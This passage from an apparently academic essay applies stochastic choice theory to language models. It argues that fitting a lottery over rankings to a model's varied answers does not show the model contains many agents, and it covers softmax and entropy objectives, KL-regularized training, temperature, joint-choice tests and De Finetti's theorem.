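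Chawla and colleagues say the gains appear where the fits have several components, and describe the fits for jokes and populations as close to a single component. Their counts do not support this description. The average effective number of components is 2.36 for half-lives, where the gains were large, and 2.31 for populations, where they were small.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) assumed the opposite in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a study of how language models choose hotel rooms. They fitted one softmax rule to each language model and called a mixture "not conceptually warranted", because they regard variation within one language model as sampling noise. But whether the variation is noise around one set of utilities is an empirical question, and Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should at least compare the single softmax rule with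 a mixture.

### Violations without a second component

Gemma 4 31B violates strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine, with a median excess of 0.033, but the fit gives it only one component. OLMo 3 7B has a larger excess of 0.077 on half-lives and also gets one component. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B has an excess of only 0.011 but an effective number of 3.12.

A single component of this kind always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it cannot explain the violations on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The frequencies may break triangle inequalities, which Chawla and colleagues did not test, or the violations may be too scattered for a second list of scores to explain many of them. In either case, evidence against one ordering plus independent noise does not necessarily support several orderings.

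### Several components for questions of fact

Four of the seven models also have several components on city populations, and four have several on half-lives, although these questions have correct answers. For example, Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in the component with the largest weight.

Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. They interpret the components for moral questions as distinct systems of value. But the fitting method is the same for both kinds of question, so the difference in interpretation comes from the subject of the questions.

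Denver resembles the uncertain alternative a in the earlier example. The model may have one fairly stable ranking of cities in which Denver's position is very uncertain. Likewise, on some moral questions, such as how to treat executives, uncertainty could produce several components even if the model doesn't have several systems of value.

### What pooling can hide

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether choices between pairs fit a lottery over rankings. Five language models chose the worse of two kinds of wrongdoing, from a list of seven that included disloyalty and unfairness. Each model received six sets of examples, each in two orders, which gave 60 tables of choice frequencies. The frequencies came from the models' token probabilities, so there was no sampling error.

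Only 13 of the 60 tables fit a lottery over rankings. In 36 tables, the more frequent choices followed a single ranking, though a table can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The lottery test counted even a tiny violation as a failure. Each table used only one order of the options, so position bias could have caused some failures. Reversing that order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

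When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve tables, four of the five averages fit a lottery. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fit one even though none of its twelve tables did. This can happen because violations in different tables can cancel out, as in the earlier example of two choosers with opposite cycles.

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over four prompts and two orders, so its components may also reflect the prompts. If two prompts always produced the ranking abc and the other two always produced bca, the fitted mixture could have two components of equal weight, even though the model never changed its ranking for a given prompt.

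### The "parliament of thoughts"

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted aggregate produces each answer. They suggest that these perspectives come from the many people who wrote the training text and the many whose feedback shaped the model. In a footnote, they say they mean only that the model behaves *as if* preference orderings generated its choices, and do not claim to explain the mechanism. They also acknowledge having no independent evidence for the perspectives.

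A parliament is a misleading analogy even for the fitted mixture, which has weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. For each comparison, the mixture draws one component at random according to these weights, and that component alone determines the choice, so the smallest component determines the choice 15% of the time. In a parliament with the same split, the largest group would win every vote.

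## Does a lottery over rankings amount to many agents?

The argument for treating a variable chooser as many agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The chooser gives different answers to the same menu.
2. Its choice frequencies fit a lottery over rankings.
3. Each ranking in that lottery is the preference ranking of an agent.
4. The chooser is therefore many agents.

Chawla and colleagues come close to making this argument when they call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", but they say they mean only that it behaves as if it were one.

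The first two premises are about choices and don't depend on what an agent is. In the third, an agent is a coherent pattern of choice. The conclusion requires a stronger notion of agent, because we can count agents only if something distinguishes each one from the others.

### One chooser who mixes on purpose

The first premise is true of most people. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, Agranov and Ortoleva asked subjects the same questions several times, and a large majority gave varying answers. This happened even when a question was asked three times in a row and the subjects knew it would be repeated. In a survey afterwards, most said they had varied their answers deliberately.

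A person with one stable set of preferences can have a reason to do this. The economist Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that someone may prefer a gamble between two options to either option. Suppose the canteen customer scores dishes for taste and health. Pie scores 5 for taste and 1 for health, salad scores 1 and 5, and soup scores 2.5 on both. The customer chooses how often to take each dish so that average taste multiplied by average health is as high as possible.

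When the menu is {salad, soup}, the best plan is to take salad a third of the time and soup the rest. The average taste is then 2 and the average health 3.33, for a product of 6.67, compared with 6.25 for soup alone and 5 for salad alone. When pie joins the menu, the best plan is to take pie and salad half the time each, for a product of 3 × 3 = 9. Adding pie raises salad's frequency from 1/3 to 1/2 because pie provides the taste that salad lacks. This violates regularity, so no lottery over rankings fits the customer's choices.

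Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Deliberately Stochastic*. In their model, a chooser who mixes options to get a better overall gamble must violate regularity somewhere, unless the chooser mixes only between equally good options. So one agent can give varying answers that no lottery over rankings can produce.

There is also field evidence of such mixing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a study of German university admissions in which students submitted several rankings of universities at once, knowing that one would be picked at random to count. Many submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even when they had no strategic reason to. Why people mix is less clear. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen find that most models based on preferences cannot fit their experimental results.

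The second premise must therefore be tested separately. It failed for both language models in the watch experiment, but it holds for any language model with finite scores if the temperature is high enough. From here on, we assume that it holds.

### Is a ranking an agent?

The best defence of the third premise is the view that an agent is just a coherent pattern of choice. When economists attribute preferences to someone, they often mean only that the person chooses as if maximizing a utility function. A ranking gives a coherent pattern of choice, since it selects one alternative from every menu and these selections never conflict. On this view, an agent doesn't need consciousness, a body or its own separate machinery.

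But a pattern requires more than one choice, and if chance draws a new ranking for every answer, each ranking determines only one. When the chooser takes a from {a, b}, the ranking could be abc, acb or cab. These rankings differ only in the choices that the same draw would have produced from menus nobody offered. The pattern is therefore hypothetical, and whether the hypothetical choices even form a ranking depends on how the chooser randomizes.

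A language model's software can draw an answer from the softmax frequencies in more than one way. One method adds double exponential noise to each score and takes the highest total, so each draw gives a ranking. Another method picks a single random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with running totals of the frequencies. In the running example's full menu, a number below 1/2 gives a, a number between 1/2 and 5/6 gives b, and anything higher gives c. If we hold the random number fixed and change the menu, the second method gives these choices:

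| Random number | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | a | a | a | b | abc |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | b | a | a | b | none |
| 0.6 to 0.667 | b | b | a | b | bac |
| 0.667 to 0.75 | b | b | a | c | none |
| 0.75 to 0.833 | b | b | c | c | none |
| 0.833 to 1 | c | b | c | c | cba |

In about 27% of draws, the choices do not follow any ranking. For example, a draw of 0.55 gives b from the full menu but a from {a, b}. The frequencies on every menu are exactly the same as with the first method. If each ranking were an agent, a programmer could remove some of the agents by changing the sampling routine, without affecting the frequencies.

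Some of the rankings would also be odd preferences for an agent to have. If we model choices between $10 and $20 with fixed utilities plus double exponential noise, some draws place $10 above $20. Echenique and Tserenjigmid similarly point out that when independent noise is added to each gamble's expected utility, a chooser may take a gamble that is worse in every respect. We would normally call such choices slips, but on the pattern view they can't be, because a preference for less money counts as one more coherent ranking.

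The number of agents also depends on how many alternatives the experimenter lists. Under the softmax rule, adding a fourth alternative raises the number of rankings with positive weight from six to 24, although the chooser is the same. With four or more alternatives, different lotteries can fit the same choice frequencies, so the frequencies may not determine which rankings count as the agents.

A defender of the pattern view can accept all this and say that little is required to count as an agent. The view then faces a harder problem, because the frequencies of the whole system can also form a coherent pattern.

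### The same frequencies from one objective

Suppose a single chooser decides how often to take each alternative on the menu. The chooser wants a high expected utility but also puts some value on unpredictability, and so picks the probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σ p(x) u(x) + T × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

H(p) is the *entropy* of the choice. It is zero if the chooser always takes the same alternative, and it is highest if all the alternatives are equally likely. The positive number T determines how much the chooser values entropy relative to utility.

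The probabilities must add up to one. To impose this, we add λ(Σ p(x) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a number still to be determined, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

u(x) − T(ln p(x) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for ln p(x) gives u(x)/T plus a constant that is the same for every alternative. We then exponentiate and choose the constant so that the probabilities add up to one:

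p(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Σ exp(u(y)/T), or p ∝ exp(u/T) for short.

This is the softmax rule. It is the only maximum, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and entropy is strictly concave.

With T = 1 and utilities of ln 3, ln 2 and 0, we get the running example. On the full menu, frequencies of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give an expected utility of 0.78 and an entropy of 1.01, for a total of 1.79. Always taking *a* would give a total of 1.10, and taking each alternative equally often would give 1.70. The same utilities and T also give the right frequencies on all three pairs.

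A single objective and a lottery over six rankings therefore both fit the frequencies in the running example exactly, so no amount of data on choice frequencies, from any menu, could favour one description over the other. On the pattern view, the lottery gives six agents and the single objective gives one.

The entropy term can represent the effort of being precise as well as a taste for variety. In *Rational Imprecision*, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) model a chooser who balances the value of choosing correctly against the effort of reducing mistakes, which they measure by the reduction in entropy. They prove that this model is equivalent to a random utility function designed to match how the brain is thought to represent value, and to a rule for the choice frequencies. Their utility function depends on the context, so it is not a random utility model in the sense used here.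 But the result shows that a utility that fluctuates inside one brain can be how a single chooser saves effort.

Entropy is one of many terms we could add to expected utility. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study choosers who maximize expected utility plus some nonlinear function of the probabilities. They give two conditions on choices, either of which identifies such a chooser. One of them generalizes the softmax rule's requirement of constant odds.

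A single chooser who maximizes expected utility minus a function of the choice probabilities alone can reproduce any lottery over rankings, if we allow any function. The economists Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2002 that the probabilities produced by fixed utilities plus noise also maximize an objective of this form, and we can write any lottery over rankings as fixed utilities plus noise. The same function works for every menu, because removing an alternative has the same effect as giving it a utility so low that it is never chosen.

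Someone defending the many-agents view could appeal to simplicity. For the three-ranking cycle, the cost function would look contrived, and "one of three rankings, equally likely" is a much shorter description, which is a fair reason to prefer the lottery in that case. For the softmax rule, the single objective is simpler because it needs only the utilities and T. But a shorter description of the frequencies is no evidence that the chooser has parts corresponding to the description's terms. Nor does the single objective prove that there is only one agent.

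### Training with a KL penalty

Developers use almost the same objective to train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. To keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model. If π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of giving the answer y to some prompt, the new probabilities π(y) should maximize

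Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem with the same steps as above and gets

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

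If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the penalty is β times the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum, so the model's choice problem is the same as that of the chooser who values entropy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

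Suppose the reference model picks a, b and c with frequencies 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rewards are 2.20, 1.10 and 0. With β = 1, training multiplies the three frequencies by 9, 3 and 1, which leaves them in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, as in the running example on the full menu. The developer has trained one model on one reward, without giving it six sets of preferences, and the varied answers are the best possible result under the training objective.

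*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the formula to rewards based on human preferences and to rewards for verifiably correct answers, but cautions that the training algorithms in use only approximate this objective. The trained model's choices across menus also may not fit any lottery over rankings, because each menu is a separate prompt.

### Changing the temperature

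In a language model, T is the temperature, which the user can often set. Halving it changes the running example's weights to 9, 4 and 1, so the ranking abc has probability 9/14 × 4/5, or about 0.51, up from 1/3. Doubling the temperature takes the square roots of the original weights and lowers the probability to about 0.24. The waiting-time lottery changes as follows:

| Ranking | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
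|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 51.4% | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| acb | 12.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| bac | 25.7% | 25.0% | 21.6% |
| bca | 2.9% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| cab | 4.9% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| cba | 2.2% | 6.7% | 10.8% |

The effective number of components, the measure that Chawla and colleagues used, rises from 3.6 to 5.1 to 5.7 as the temperature increases, and falls to 1 as the temperature approaches zero. The network and its scores stay the same. If the lottery described a population of agents inside the network, a user could change that population by adjusting the temperature.

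One reply is that the agents belong to the whole system, including the sampler, and that changing the temperature is like giving a person a drug. All six rankings also keep some weight at every positive temperature, so perhaps the same agents remain and only their shares change. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the weights are evidence about the network. It also implies that three stored weights and a random draw are enough to make six agents.

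So fitting a lottery over rankings is not enough to make something many agents, unless "agent" means only a ranking with positive weight in the lottery. On that definition, the argument's conclusion restates its second premise.

### Many agents without a lottery

The reverse inference fails too. Three people with lasting preferences of their own, who rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab, are separate agents by any ordinary standard. If they draw lots and let the winner decide, they produce the three-ranking cycle, which a lottery over rankings describes exactly.

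Suppose they vote by majority instead. Two of the three prefer a to b, so the group always takes a from {a, b}. It likewise always takes b over c, and c over a. The three frequencies add up to 3, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so no lottery over rankings can produce these choices. The members and their rankings are the same as before, and only the rule for combining their preferences has changed.

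Bargaining can have the same effect. Suppose one person ranks the alternatives abc and another ranks them cba. Given the full menu, they settle on b as a compromise, since each would rather have b for certain than toss a coin between a and c. Given only {a, b}, they have no compromise, so they toss a coin. Adding c to the menu therefore raises b's frequency from 1/2 to 1, which violates regularity.

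A lottery over rankings describes a group whose members take turns at random and never influence each other's choices. If a language model contained several parts with their own preferences, and it answered by weighing those preferences against each other, we would have no reason to expect its answer frequencies to fit a lottery. The failure of both models in the watch experiment is therefore not evidence against many agents.

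### When preferences affect the menu

Even people who choose alone and never compromise can produce choice frequencies that no lottery over rankings can reproduce, if their preferences affect which menus they see. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food-delivery platform in a city where half the users prefer a sushi restaurant, a, to a pizzeria, b, and the other half prefer b. Everyone ranks a third restaurant, c, last. Because c serves expensive sushi, the platform shows it mainly to sushi lovers. They see {a, b, c} with probability 0.9 and {a, b} with probability 0.1, and the probabilities are reversed for pizza lovers.

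Only 10% of the users who see {a, b} are sushi lovers, so a's frequency is 0.1. Among those who see {a, b, c}, 90% are sushi lovers, so a's frequency is 0.9. No user's choice between a and b depends on c, but the difference in frequencies makes c look like a powerful decoy for a.

Wang proves that rational choosers can produce any choice frequencies if the people choosing can change with the menu. A random utility model without menu-independence can do so for the same reason, except that one person's utilities change instead of the people. The frequencies then need not satisfy regularity, the Block–Marschak inequalities or any other condition for a lottery.

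The data can still be informative if we know how often each menu appears. On the platform, half the users see each menu. Users who order a from the short menu make up 5% of all users, and those who order a from the long menu make up 45%. All of them prefer a to b. The other 50% order b, so they prefer b to a. If everyone saw {a, b}, exactly half would order a. If everyone saw {a, b, c}, between 45% and 50% would, since the 5% who ordered a from the short menu might have preferred c. When the same population sees both menus, adding c cannot raise a's share.

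Assigning menus to a language model at random avoids this problem. The problem can return in records of ordinary use, where people with different requests and instructions also offer different options. It can also arise within a single model that draws up its own shortlist before choosing. Suppose the model sometimes favours sushi throughout an answer, and tends to list more sushi restaurants when it does. Even if it followed a single ranking within each answer, its choices from those shortlists could violate regularity. It is therefore not necessary either for the choices of many agents to fit a lottery over rankings, even when each agent always takes the best available alternative.

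## What evidence would make the mixture more than a restatement?

A lottery over rankings that fits a table of choice frequencies only restates the table unless it also predicts something the table doesn't contain. The table shows how often the chooser takes each alternative from each menu, but not which answers tend to occur together. The lottery's predictions about which answers occur together depend on how many answers each drawn ranking governs. A draw is *fresh* if its ranking governs only one answer and *held* if it governs several. The frequencies on single menus are the same either way.

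### Several answers from one draw

In Fishburn's four-alternative example, the matched lottery (abcd or badc) and the crossed lottery (abdc or bacd) have the same choice frequencies on every menu. Suppose the chooser now answers {a, b} and {c, d} one after the other. The pairs of answers have the following probabilities:

| Answers | Matched, held | Crossed, held | Either lottery, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
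| a and c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a and d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b and c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b and d | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

If one ranking is drawn and kept for both choices, choosing a over b always comes with choosing c over d under the matched lottery, and never does under the crossed lottery. If a new ranking is drawn for each choice, the two choices should be uncorrelated.

But a lack of correlation between these two answers doesn't show that the chooser draws a new ranking for each question. If all four rankings have weight 1/4, a chooser who draws one ranking and keeps it also gives each pair of answers with probability 1/4. Repeating a question does distinguish the two cases, because a chooser who keeps one ranking gives the same answer to {a, b} both times, while one who draws a new ranking each time does so only half the time.

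### Counting cycles

Cycles provide another test. Take the lottery with equal weights on abc, bca and cab, and ask the chooser about all three pairs. With a held draw, the answers follow one ranking and never form a cycle. With fresh draws, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with probability 2/3 each, so the answers form one cycle or its reverse with probability

(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

Rubinstein and Segal (2012) prove in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* that no other lottery over three alternatives produces cycles more often. Let s be the sum p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a), which lies between 1 and 2 for any lottery. Three numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the probability of a cycle is at most (s/3)³ + (1 − s/3)³. This bound is largest at s = 1 and s = 2, where it equals 1/3.

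So at least two thirds of such triples are free of cycles even if the chooser redraws every time. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a small number of cycles doesn't show that someone has fixed preferences and makes occasional mistakes. In the running example with weights 3, 2 and 1, fresh draws give a cycle only 20% of the time.

More alternatives make the test sharper. If every pair splits evenly and each answer uses a fresh draw, the answers to all ten pairs from five alternatives fit a single ranking with probability 120/1,024, or about 12%. For the 45 pairs from ten alternatives, the probability is about one in ten million. If one draw is held for all the answers, the probability is 1 in both cases.

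A chooser can also keep part of a draw from one answer to the next. Suppose a is worth 3 or 0 with equal probability, b is always worth 2, and c is always worth 1. The chooser remembers values only from the previous comparison. If it compares a with b, b with c, and then c with a, it draws a new value for a in the last comparison, and its answers form a cycle whenever a is first worth 3 and then 0. This happens a quarter of the time, which is the most that Rubinstein and Segal find possible with this kind of memory. If it instead compares b with c, c with a, and then a with b, it remembers a's value and its answers never form a cycle. A cycle rate that depends on the order of the questions is therefore a sign that a draw lasts for some answers but not all.

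### What joint choices identify

If we can observe joint choices across any number of menus, they determine the distribution of preferences. *Random Non-Expected Utility* proves this for preferences of any kind. With finitely many alternatives, we can hold one draw of preferences fixed and learn its ranking from its choices between every pair. Repeating this over many draws lets us count how often each ranking occurs.

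Fewer menus can be enough if we restrict the preferences. For gambles with three prizes, *Random Non-Expected Utility* shows that joint choices from three pairs at a time determine the distribution of weighted-utility preferences. Joint choices can also reveal what kind of component a mixture contains. The paper constructs a population that has no expected-utility maximizers but has the same choice frequencies on every menu as a population made up entirely of them. Some people in the first population prefer gamble p to gamble q, but reverse that preference when both are mixed half and half with the same third gamble. An expected-utility maximizer never does this, so two answers from the same person can distinguish the populations.

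We can even measure how often a draw lasts from one answer to the next. Li (2022), in *Dynamic Random Choice*, extends the Block–Marschak polynomials to repeated choices. In the running example, K(a, {a, b}) is the weight of the ranking cab. Write p(a, D; a, E) for the probability that the chooser takes a from D on one occasion and from E on the next, and let X be the full menu. The probability that cab governs both answers is then

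p(a, {a, b}; a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b}; a, X) − p(a, X; a, {a, b}) + p(a, X; a, X).

If the chooser keeps the same ranking, this is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1, the weight of cab. If the chooser draws a new ranking each time, it is 0.36 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.01, the square of that weight. A value of 0.055 would fit a chooser who keeps the ranking half the time and otherwise redraws.

The same calculation for every pair of rankings gives how often each ranking follows each other one. Li proves that, with three alternatives on each occasion, exactly one distribution over sequences of rankings fits the data if all these joint polynomials are non-negative and the data meet a consistency condition. The condition is that, averaged over the earlier answers, the frequency with which the chooser takes each alternative later doesn't depend on the earlier menu. With larger sets of alternatives on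 several occasions, these conditions are not sufficient.

If the chooser keeps the ranking it draws, its later choices depend on its earlier ones. In the running example, the chooser takes a over c 3/4 of the time. Once it has taken a over b, its ranking must be abc, acb or cab, which have weights 20/60, 10/60 and 6/60. The first two rank a above c, so the frequency of a over c rises to 30/36, or 5/6. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, give the example of voters, who are more likely to vote Republican in one election if they did so in the previous one.

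Frick and colleagues show that this dependence has limits. Suppose 60% of consumers choose brand x from {x, y}, and 60% still choose it when z is added. Anyone who chooses x from the larger menu would also choose it from the smaller one, so the same consumers must be choosing x in both cases, because the shares are equal. Their next choices must then have the same frequencies whether or not the first menu included z. If seeing z changes what they buy next, their later choices depend on more than a lasting preference.

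### Correlation without several rankings

One ranking with a varying amount of noise can also produce correlated answers. Suppose a chooser always ranks the alternatives abcd, but answers both questions carefully half the time and flips a coin for each the other half. The chooser takes a over b 75% of the time and c over d 75% of the time. If the two answers were independent, both would follow the ranking 56% of the time. Instead, both follow it 62.5% of the time, because the chooser is careful on both questions or on neither. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* derives a similar pattern, in which low noise tends to affect several choices at once and mistakes are never negatively correlated.

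Asking the same question again can distinguish varying noise from several rankings. In this example, everyone who picks b over a is flipping a coin, so half of them would pick a the second time. Someone with a stable ranking that places b above a would pick b again.

One answer can also influence another. *Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) studies pairs of choosers who may both respond to something the researcher doesn't see, such as two people who carry umbrellas because of the weather. If the weather is the only connection between them, the menu offered to one person cannot affect how often the other chooses each alternative. *Correlated choice* calls this condition *marginality*.

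Marginality can fail under a softmax rule over pairs of answers. Suppose a chooser gives the pairs (a, c) and (b, d) weight 2, and (a, d) and (b, c) weight 1. From the menus {a, b} and {c, d}, the chooser takes a half the time. If the second menu contains only c, the frequency of a rises to 2/3, so the second menu affects the first choice. Chambers and colleagues prove that marginality always fails for a softmax rule over pairs, unless the two choices are independent.

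Marginality can hold even when no hidden draw explains the choices. Suppose a chooser picks one alternative from {a, b} or {a, c}, then one from {x, y} or {x, z}, and takes each alternative half the time whatever the other menu is. In three of the four menu combinations, the chooser takes either both a and x or neither. When the menus are {a, c} and {x, z}, the chooser takes exactly one of a and x.

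If a held draw fixed the answers to all four menus, the answer to {a, b} would match the answers to {x, y} and {x, z}, and the answer to {x, y} would match the answer to {a, c}. The answers to {a, c} and {x, z} would then have to match too, but they never do. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) calls such choices *entangled*. A language model could produce them by answering the first question at random and then choosing its second answer based on the first answer and both menus.

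Further conditions can exclude such cases. Chambers and colleagues prove that some lottery over pairs of rankings fits if marginality holds, the joint Block–Marschak polynomials are non-negative, and at least one chooser's frequencies come from a unique lottery. With three alternatives, the last condition is met whenever any lottery fits that chooser's frequencies.

### The dispute over human choices

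Psychologists have already argued about whether people draw a new ranking for each choice or keep the same one across choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, which had found apparently cyclic preferences between gambles, and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Using mixtures of rankings, they concluded that many data sets were consistent with transitive preferences, even where the majority choices formed a cycle.

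Their model assumes a fresh draw for every choice. In a comment published the same year, Michael Birnbaum argued for assuming instead that a person keeps one set of preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes makes errors, and that the preferences may change between blocks. He objected that using only choice frequencies discards the pattern of answers within each block, which can show whether the preferences are transitive.

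To see the force of this objection, consider three choosers who all take each alternative half the time in every pair:

| Chooser | Share of blocks with a cycle |
|---|---|
| abc or cba, held for the block | 0% |
| abc or cba, drawn afresh for each answer | 25% |
| One of two opposite cycles, held for the block | 100% |

A test of pair frequencies treats all three as equally transitive, although the last chooser never has a ranking.

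Errors complicate the count of cycles, because someone who holds the ranking abc but gets each answer wrong independently with probability 0.1 will give cyclic answers 9% of the time. Asking each question twice within a block gives an estimate of the error rate. At a 10% error rate, the two answers disagree 18% of the time if the person keeps one ranking throughout the block, whichever ranking it is. If a new ranking is drawn for each answer, and either option is equally likely to rank higher, the two answers disagree half the time.

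Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Ying Guo replied that counting patterns also requires an independence assumption, namely that the blocks are independent of each other. Counting patterns requires far more data too. Five gambles form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and only 120 of them correspond to rankings.

They also pointed out that the researcher has to know where each block begins and ends. Suppose a person has the ranking abc while answering {a, b} and {b, c}, and then switches to cba before answering {a, c}. The answers are a, b and c, which form a cycle even though the person had a ranking at every point. Conversely, someone who starts with this cyclic preference and switches to its reverse before the last question gives answers that follow the ranking abc.

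In 2012 Birnbaum reported that the answers in the Regenwetter group's data violated independence. The next year, Cha and colleagues, including Regenwetter, replied that his tests had unknown false-positive rates and that the violations did not replicate within participants. The mixture model fits the answer frequencies whether or not the answers are independent, so its fit cannot establish how long a person keeps a ranking.

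### Held draws in a language model

Experimenters have more control over the draws of a language model than over those of a person. When they send the same prompt in separate calls, the software draws new random numbers each time, and no information passes between calls unless the system has a shared memory. The answers are therefore independent for a fixed model and fixed settings. Experimenters cannot use the calls that estimate choice frequencies to detect a draw that persists from one answer to the next, however many calls they make.

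The model's later answers in a conversation can depend on its earlier ones, but only through the text. The software may store internal values to save time, but it computes these from the text so far. Two runs with the same text therefore have the same probabilities for what comes next, whatever random numbers produced the text.

This makes consistency hard to interpret. Suppose a model first chooses a over b with probability 3/5. It then chooses a over c with probability 5/6 if it chose a the first time, and 5/8 if it chose b. These probabilities give the same joint frequencies as drawing one ranking from the running example's lottery and using it for both answers. But the model may have produced them without selecting a ranking before its first answer, by conditioning on that answer and giving a second one consistent with it.

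A model that reasons before answering can record the ranking it has drawn. For example, it might write that it will put low prices first and then apply this rule to every menu, so the written rule would serve as the ranking. If the software deletes the reasoning before the next question, only the answer remains to guide later choices.

A language model may also imitate its earlier answers more crudely, repeating "A" because of the label. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) address a similar problem in repeated games. Their statistical model adds a bonus to whichever action the language model chose in the previous round, so that they don't mistake repetition for a preference. If experimenters shuffle the labels between questions, copying a label won't create a correlation between alternatives.

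### A comparison that separates the two

An experimenter could test whether a model keeps one drawn ranking across menus or imitates its earlier answers by asking about each menu in a separate call. The model first reads a description of a, b, c and d and writes some general reasoning, without seeing any menu. The experimenter then copies this opening text into separate calls, adding {a, b} to one and {c, d} to another, so that neither call contains the other's answer. If the answers are correlated across many openings, the correlation must come from the opening text.

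The full comparison has four conditions. Suppose that a held draw would come from the matched lottery, so that a goes with c and b goes with d:

| Condition | Text before {c, d} | Prediction if the opening holds the draw | Prediction if the model imitates its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A new opening | No correlation | No correlation |
| Continued | The opening and the first answer | a with c, b with d | a with c, b with d |
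| Branched | The opening only | a with c, b with d | No correlation |
| Swapped | The opening and the opposite first answer | Follows the original answer | Follows the swapped answer |

In the swapped condition, the experimenter changes the answer recorded in the transcript from a to b, or from b to a, before asking about {c, d}. If the answer was changed from a to b, a model whose opening text favours a and c should still choose c, while a model that imitates the transcript should choose d.

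The branched condition needs a new opening for each trial, since repeated calls from one opening only show how strongly that opening determines the answers. With 100 openings and no correlation, the two answers would fit the matched lottery's pattern about 50 times, and would fit it 70 times or more in only about one experiment in 25,000. The experimenter could also add menus of alternatives that the opening doesn't mention, because if the reasoning just lists "a over b, c over d", agreement tests only whether the model can follow its own list.

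A positive result would make the mixture predictive, because we could read one opening and predict choices from many menus. But each component would be text the model had written for itself, much like a persona in a prompt, so the result would not show that the network contained separate choosers before it wrote the text.

### De Finetti's theorem

Correlation between answers cannot show that there are separate agents, even when a held mixture fits the joint frequencies perfectly. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied *exchangeable* sequences, in which the probability of a series of answers doesn't depend on their order. He proved that if such a sequence can be extended without end, its probabilities are the same as those of a mixture in which a frequency p is drawn at random and each answer is then an independent draw with that frequency.

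An urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball illustrates the theorem. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of red, black, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of the sequence, although each draw changes the probabilities for the next one.

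The urn is therefore equivalent to a mixture in which p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, this mixture gives red, red, black a probability of

∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, with p running from 0 to 1.

But nobody selected a value of p at the start. Each draw from the urn makes the same result more likely on later draws. A language model that becomes more likely to repeat each answer it has given could produce the same probabilities, and we could describe it as a mixture of infinitely many choosers, each with fixed answer frequencies.

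The theorem doesn't cover every finite sequence. Suppose a model is asked the same two-option question twice and always gives different answers. The two possible orders may be equally likely, but no mixture fits. A chooser that independently picks the first option with probability p each time gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2, so a mixture of such choosers must repeat its answer at least half the time.

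With several menus, a version of the theorem applies if the order of the answers to each menu makes no difference. Each component is then a table of choice frequencies covering all the menus. These frequencies can lie between zero and one, and they need not come from a ranking. A held mixture of rankings therefore makes stronger predictions than exchangeability does, but a model can still satisfy them by imitating the transcript. To show that the components are more than a way of describing correlated answers, we need evidence from outside the sequence.

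### Components that carry over to other tasks

If the components correspond to something lasting, we should be able to identify one from a model's answers in one task and use it to predict the model's choices in another. Abels and colleagues tested this kind of transfer, but they used a single utility function for each model and prompt. They compared standard preference questions with three games, using Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

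The 15 sets of preference questions asked the models to divide money or to trade money against environmental benefits. In each game, a language model and a scripted partner received 10 tokens per round for up to five rounds:

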